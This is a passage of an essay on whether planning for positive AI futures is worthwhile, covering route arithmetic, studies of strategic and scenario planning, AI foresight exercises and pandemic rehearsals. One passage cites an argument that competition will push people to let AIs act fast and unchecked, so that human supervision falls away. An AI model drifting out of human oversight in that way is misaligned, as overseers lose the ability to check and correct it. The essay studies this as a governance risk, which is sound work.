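The arithmetic at the start assumed that adding a route never harms the others, but it can. A country that secretly builds an AI leviathan in case a moratorium fails gives its rivals a strong reason not to sign the moratorium. Suppose the moratorium has a 50% chance of success on its own, and the secret project has a 20% chance but reduces the moratorium's chance to 35%. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.65 × 0.8 = 48%, so the country would do slightly better with the moratorium alone.

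Splitting money and effort between routes can also reduce the chance of success. Suppose a government has nine units of money. If a research project has a 30% chance of success with three units and a 50% chance with nine, the government should fund three independent projects, which gives a 66% chance that at least one works. But if a treaty is worthless unless nearly every major power signs, a third of the effort may achieve almost nothing. If three such routes each have a 5% chance with three units, the chance that any works is only 14%, while putting all nine units into one might give it a 60% chance. Several routes are most useful when a small investment in each achieves something.

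People can also add a route by preparing for a future they aren't trying to bring about. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes one future in which humans direct AI helpers and another in which autonomous AIs do whatever they think best. The author has mixed feelings about the second, which most people presumably don't want, but thinks that it will probably happen and that people should prepare for it now. But preparing by researching how to make autonomous AIs kind could also make people more willing to build them.

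Keeping options open costs money. Suppose a state keeps training nurses and plumbers in case robots can't replace them. The programme costs 1 unit a year and would be worth 30 if the robots failed, which has a 40% chance of happening. Its expected value is therefore 12 units, so it isn't worthwhile if the government has to fund it for twenty years, at a total cost of 20 units, before finding out whether the robots work. A better forecast of when it will find out would help the government decide, so the objection still has some force.

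Those who fund such options are often not the ones who benefit. Mengesha argues that AI companies gain from speed, while the benefits of slowing down or keeping emergency capacity ready go to everyone, so each company would rather leave these measures to the others. A plan may therefore lose most of its routes before they are needed. Mengesha points out, for example, that without steady funding, monitoring systems decay into occasional check-ins that give no warning.

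### Does every route lead to the same place?

Routes to the same goal can produce very different societies. For example, the goal that nobody has to work could be met if the state owns the machines and pays everyone an income, if each person owns a share of the machines, or if a few companies hand out money to keep customers happy. In the last case, people depend on the companies' goodwill, so a minister who cares about freedom might not count it as reaching her goal.

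The route can also change the goal without anyone deciding to change it. Many people who want AI helpers intend to keep humans in charge. But *Four visions of Transformative AI success* argues that people who let their AIs make fast decisions, for reasons nobody else understands, will outcompete people who check everything. Human supervision might then quickly fall to almost nothing, and a society that chose AI helpers could end up with autonomous AIs instead.

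People also can't always switch routes later. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat AI policies as provisional and build in ways to reverse them, because early measures can lock in a course that is hard to correct with later regulation. For instance, a basic income that depends on a few companies' profits gives every recipient a reason to protect those companies. If a government later wants to break them up, most voters may oppose it.

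She should therefore decide which results she would accept before she counts her routes. If only two of her three independent routes lead to a society she wants, her chance of success is 51%, not 66%. To decide, she needs a fairly clear idea of what she wants from the goal, for example whether a secure income is enough or people must also have some control over where it comes from.

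## Is planning worthwhile if the plan is never carried out?

A minister may spend years on several ways to share the gains from AI and then find that none of them work. Her planning may still have been worthwhile, and this is the remaining reply to the objection. Premise 1 says a positive objective is useful only if it helps people decide what to do now. This leaves out anything they learn from planning that helps them later.

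### Eisenhower's maps

The best-known version of this reply comes from Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Normandy landings before he became US president. According to the Eisenhower Library, he told a conference on emergency preparedness on 14 November 1957 that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything," a statement he said he had heard long ago in the Army. People often quote a version with "useless" and "indispensable" instead, which the quotation site WIST (2010) found in Richard Nixon's *Six Crises*.

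*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces the story Eisenhower told just before the remark. Before America entered the First World War, officers at the Army's staff college in Leavenworth practised on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in France. Some young reformers thought this was silly and wanted maps of places where the Army might really fight, so the college switched to maps of areas such as Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

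It's an odd story for his purpose, because the old maps would have been very useful. But Eisenhower's point was that nobody can tell in advance which maps they will need. An emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way people planned. They have to discard their plans and start again, but people who haven't been planning can't start intelligently. In another speech, Eisenhower said war always comes in a way nobody expected, and gave Pearl Harbor as an example.

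"Worthless" is surely an exaggeration from someone who had carried out the detailed plans for Normandy. Unlike people who plan for AI, his officers also knew what they wanted, which was to win the war, and were uncertain only about the circumstances. The remark supports planning as practice for emergencies, but it doesn't show that people can find out what they want by designing an ideal society.

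### What could an abandoned plan leave behind?

Even if machines can't do all the work, having wanted a world without work may still help people share leisure more fairly. How much it helps depends on whether they know why they wanted it. Suppose machines can do 40% of the work. Everyone could work 24 hours a week instead of 40, or 60% of people could keep working 40 hours while the others stopped. The total amount of leisure is the same. Someone who knows only that she likes the idea of a world without work can't choose between these. If she knows she liked it because parents would see more of their children, she will probably choose the shorter week. So planners should write down why they wanted something as well as what they wanted.

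Besides clarifying values, planning might expose disagreements early, help people respond faster to events, and build working relationships between people who will need each other later. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Possible benefit | What would show it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer values | People's reasons still guide them when the technology turns out differently | Their values change with the wording of the exercise |
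| Disagreements found early | Planners settle a dispute, or work around it, before it does harm | They find the dispute and nothing changes |
| Faster response | In a crisis that wasn't in the plan, planners make good decisions sooner than similar people who didn't plan | They waste time trying to apply the old plan |
| Working relationships | In a crisis, people know whom to call and who is in charge | The people who planned together have left by then |

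A fair test of any of these needs a comparison group, preferably assigned at random, because people who like planning probably differ in other ways from people who don't.

Only the first benefit depends much on having a positive goal. A ministry can practise fast decisions and get to know the AI companies by rehearsing a cyberattack. So evidence for the last two benefits, however strong, would support emergency drills more than setting positive goals.

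### Do organisations that plan perform better?

Many studies have tested whether planning helps organisations. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combines 31 studies of companies and public bodies, averaging 278 organisations each. "Strategic planning" here means analysing an organisation and its surroundings, then setting goals and working out how to reach them. The 87 correlations between planning and performance averaged 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

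That relationship is modest. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, an organisation that plans more than most has about a 57% chance of performing better than most, compared with about 43% for one that plans less than most.

*Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, an older meta-analysis of 2,496 organisations, also found modest correlations between planning and financial performance, along with extensive measurement problems. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022) corrected for some of these problems in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, which analysed 183 samples. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), they found a definite correlation that was stable over time, though manufacturers benefited more than other firms. The university presents this as a clear answer to managers who doubt that planning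 is worthwhile in turbulent times.

But a correlation can't show that planning caused the success. Successful organisations can afford more planners, and good managers may both plan more and perform better for other reasons. Imagine that planning has no effect on success and that half of all organisations are well run. Three-quarters of the well-run ones plan and three-quarters succeed, while a quarter of the badly run ones plan and a quarter succeed. Then 62.5% of the planners succeed, compared with 37.5% of the others, and the correlation is 0.25, slightly higher than the one George and colleagues found.

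Some of the correlation may also come from the way researchers collected the data. In most of the studies, the same survey measured both planning and performance, so a manager who was proud of her organisation could rate it highly on both. Studies that drew on several sources found weaker relationships. Among American companies, the estimated correlation between formal planning and achieving goals is about 0.42 in single-source studies and 0.25 in studies with several sources. In single-source studies that measure efficiency instead, it is 0.06. One of two statistical tests also suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

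I think George and colleagues go too far in concluding that planning "works" and that its critics lack evidence. One of those critics, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, argued that planning doesn't necessarily lead to strategic thinking, and a correlation between planning and performance can't show whether he was right. George and colleagues do call for better research, such as comparing public bodies before and after a reform that requires them to plan.

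The reply to premise 1 faces a more basic problem. Most of these organisations presumably made plans in order to carry them out, and planning was most strongly related to achieving the planned goals, so the findings provide little evidence about plans that nobody uses. George and colleagues also found no studies of planning by several organisations working together, which AI governance usually requires.

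The evidence about working relationships is mixed. Planning that involved more people was significantly less strongly associated with performance than formal planning was. However, *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021), which combined 60 studies, suggests that taking part in setting budgets can help managers do their jobs by clarifying what those jobs are. If that's right, managers might keep some of the benefit after they abandon the budget, at least until a reorganisation changes their jobs.

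### What do scenarios do to people's judgement?

Studies of scenario planning bear more directly on the question, because people who use the method test their decisions against several imagined futures, most of which never happen. The method became famous after Royal Dutch Shell used it and coped well with the 1973 oil crisis.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggested that scenarios work by using one mental bias, the *conjunction fallacy*, to counter another, overconfidence, which makes people's forecasts too narrow. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. For example, in 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations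 the next year. They asked another group about a break in relations *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland, and that group gave a higher probability. If several conflicting stories all seem likely for this reason, people may realise how little they know.

In Schoemaker's experiments, business students gave wider ranges for things like their company's profit margin after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. But in Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were *more* confident in their forecasts than a control group. Both groups forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead. It's hard to say what explains the difference between the studies, because Schoemaker had no control group and Kuhn and Sniezek's students knew less about the subject.

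Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts instead. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies, where business executives and officials judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Two of the workshops went like this:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were.
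2. Each expert read one scenario, assigned partly at random, and discussed it with a group.
3. The group members voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that scenario, and each expert answered the original questions again.
4. The groups presented all the scenarios to each other, and everyone answered a third time.

Working through scenarios at one workshop led participants to change almost 70% of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

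After a single scenario, people tended to favour investments that suited it. When the group had found an investment useful in the scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts may partly have been agreeing with votes they had just cast. Still, the result is a reason for caution about AI exercises that present only one future. Imagining a 2040 in which a port expansion is useful may make people want to build it, without making it any more useful in the real 2040.

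The third workshop's results are more encouraging for planners. In it, 27 experts said how they would fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favoring the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before they saw any scenarios to 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. If this is a real effect, planning for several futures may make people less attached to any one plan.

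However, none of the workshops had a control group, so talking to colleagues all day might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so tests that treat them as independent probably make the result look more certain than it is. Phadnis and colleagues measured which options people preferred, not whether those options turned out better.

*A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) reports that there is still little reliable evidence that scenario planning works. In its experiments, volunteers did parts of a scenario exercise about organisations such as a zoo or a sweet company, using descriptions that were more or less threatening. Even very small changes in the information biased people's thinking in several ways. This matters for the claim that planning clarifies values. If people reject a world without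 work after reading a gloomy description and welcome it after reading a cheerful one, their reactions may reflect the description more than their values.

Supporters of planning often rely on success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. The credit union's managers considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth. They then reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. But they had to act on the scenario before the collapse, so the story doesn't really show that an unused plan is worthwhile. We also rarely hear about organisations that considered many scenarios and failed anyway.

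### What have the AI exercises measured?

People have run several kinds of exercise about AI's future, including some about good futures. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants described a plausible and attractive world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. They wrote a timeline, answered questions about how their world worked and told stories about ordinary days in it. Requiring a timeline was a good idea because entrants had to explain how their world got through the dangerous years before 2045. The judges could assess how plausible and appealing each world was, but they couldn't tell whether designing it had helped anyone make a better decision.

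In 2025 the Foresight Institute, another non-profit, published two scenarios called *AI Pathways*. One describes a future with powerful but controllable "Tool AI", which has little ability to act by itself. The other combines defensive acceleration with widely distributed power. The institute developed the scenarios through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. The forecasts could show whether the world seems to be heading towards either scenario, but nobody compared the participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, so it's unclear whether the exercise improved anyone's judgement.

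A discussion under the announcement showed how a scenario can reveal a disagreement. A reader was surprised that nearly all the interviewed experts preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, because only one of 39 people in his own survey had wanted to ban AI agents. One of the organisers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as temporary and might have reacted differently to a permanent arrangement. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI agents was therefore about whether Tool AI would be temporary or permanent. This is only one exchange, but a government that wanted to restrict AI agents would benefit from finding out which kind of restriction people supported before it drafted the law.

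Finding a disagreement doesn't always help resolve it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated existential risks for months. Although they had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words, their estimates of the risk from AI didn't converge, and the organisers couldn't explain why.

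*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies, choosing which technologies to develop and which policies to adopt. Its designers have published lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. They found that races between players were destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These lessons seem sensible, but they come from the facilitators' own observations, and the games are much better evidence of how people behave under the designers' rules than of how AI will develop.

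Games seem more promising as a way to build working relationships. Someone who has spent a day negotiating a pretend treaty with a person from an AI company will probably find it easier to phone that person in a crisis. A cheap experiment could help test this. The organisers could choose half the applicants by lot to play the game and give the others a written briefing, then put both groups through a different simulated crisis six months later.

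No exercise can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible pathways. Convergence Analysis cites a study that described AI's future with 14 features, such as who leads development and how fast it goes. The features had 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four. An exercise can still be useful if its lessons carry over to futures that nobody rehearsed, as Eisenhower claimed they did for the officers at Leavenworth.

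### Rehearsing a pandemic

COVID-19 tested that claim on a large scale, because governments had rehearsed for pandemics for years. In October 2016, Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic. In 2019, the US health department ran its own influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, which revealed confusion over which agency was in charge. That October, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus. Britain and the United States still struggled badly with COVID-19 in 2020.

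These exercises did expose problems early, which is one benefit planners hope for, but that is of little use if nobody fixes the problems. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic later found that the government had failed to act on many of the lessons from its exercises. Holding the exercises may even have made people feel safer.

Still, the British planning wasn't entirely wasted. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic. They used this draft as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which went through Parliament in less than a week in March 2020. The draft saved them time even though they had planned for the wrong disease. I think this is the best example of the benefit claimed in the reply to premise 1, although the Act's quick passage doesn't show that it was a good law.

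South Korea seems to have gained more from an exercise. Reuters reported that in December 2019 its health officials rehearsed an outbreak in which a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to test for a new coronavirus, and used the method a few weeks later. This case supports Eisenhower's view less, because the emergency closely resembled the rehearsal. It is also hard to separate the effect of the exercise from that of the reforms South Korea made after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, since we can't observe how 2020 would have gone without the exercises.

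### Plans that mostly reassure people

An unused plan can also do harm. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes what he calls "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. Their main effect is to persuade people that somebody is in charge. One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for a large spill off Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service, and help arrived hours later than planned. Clarke also describes how planners treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war as if it were much like evacuating people before a hurricane.

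Clarke thinks such documents are most likely when people have little experience to base a plan on. A fire brigade can base its plans on thousands of past house fires. Nobody has any experience of a society where machines do all the work, so a government's plan for one could easily become a fantasy document. AI's uncertain course is therefore a problem for the reply to premise 1 too. The less people know about AI, the more they need planning to be useful even if the plan isn't, and the easier it is for them to write something that only looks like a plan.

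Imagining a future can also make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the reverse can happen when an outcome is hard to imagine. People who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A planning exercise might therefore make people too confident of familiar AI futures and too dismissive of strange ones.

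Such errors can change decisions. The minister in the earlier example should introduce a basic income only if the chance of full automation is above 12.5%. If a vivid story about life in 2045 raises her estimate from 10% to 15%, she will decide to introduce it without having learned anything new about the technology.

Another danger is that part of a plan turns into a target. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues argue that managers underestimate the side effects of specific, challenging goals. People neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take more risks and sometimes cheat. When Sears gave its car mechanics a sales target of $147 an hour, they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and produced the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

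Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory that specific goals improve performance, replied that the paper relied too much on anecdotes and ignored a large body of experiments. They have a point, since a few scandals can't show how often goals do harm. But both sides could be right, because the experiments mostly use simple tasks where the goal captures what people want, and a goal rarely captures what a whole society wants.

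Suppose a government that wants to free people from unpleasant work sets a target of automating 30% of all working hours by 2035. Office work is easier to automate than cleaning, so officials could meet the target by replacing illustrators and translators, many of whom like their jobs, while the cleaners keep working nights. If officials judged the result by the broad goal instead, they would see that the policy had failed.

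### When is an unused plan worth its cost?

Suppose a plan takes 1 unit of effort to make and has a 5% chance of being used, which would bring a benefit worth 10 units. The expected benefit from using the plan is then 0.5 units, half the effort spent on it. To break even, the planning must produce a benefit worth about 0.53 units in the 95% of cases where the plan isn't used.

A plan that is never carried out can still do good or harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that planning speeds up a later response, which does 3 units of good, and a 10% chance that it misleads people, which does 5 units of harm. Its average value is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which isn't enough to justify the planning. If the planners can halve the chance of misleading people, the value rises to 0.65 and the planning is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the studies so far don't provide real ones. The example does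 show that preventing a plan from misleading people can matter as much as getting more out of it.

Whether planning is worthwhile also depends on how much time and money it takes. A one-day workshop on a world without work needs to achieve very little to be worth holding, but a ministry that spends five years on a detailed blueprint needs a decent chance of using it. A plan is more likely to be worthwhile if parts of it can be used in several scenarios. A draft law for emergency payments could be useful whether people lose their jobs to machines or to a recession, while a timetable for closing the job centres is useful in only one scenario.

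Planners can guard against some of the dangers by working through at least one future in which their favourite policy fails, and by asking participants for their probability estimates before the scenarios begin, so that any change is visible. The people who would have to respond should take part themselves instead of sending consultants. Someone with a budget should be accountable for each weakness the exercise finds, because otherwise a government can hold a successful exercise, publish a frank report and be no better prepared.

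None of this guarantees that people will learn what they value. A minister could check by asking her planners, a year after they gave up on full automation, to choose between the 24-hour week for everyone and no work for 40% of people. The planning was useful in the way that defenders of positive goals say it is if the planners' old notes help them choose, but not if the notes contain only a timetable for the robots that turned out to be wrong.
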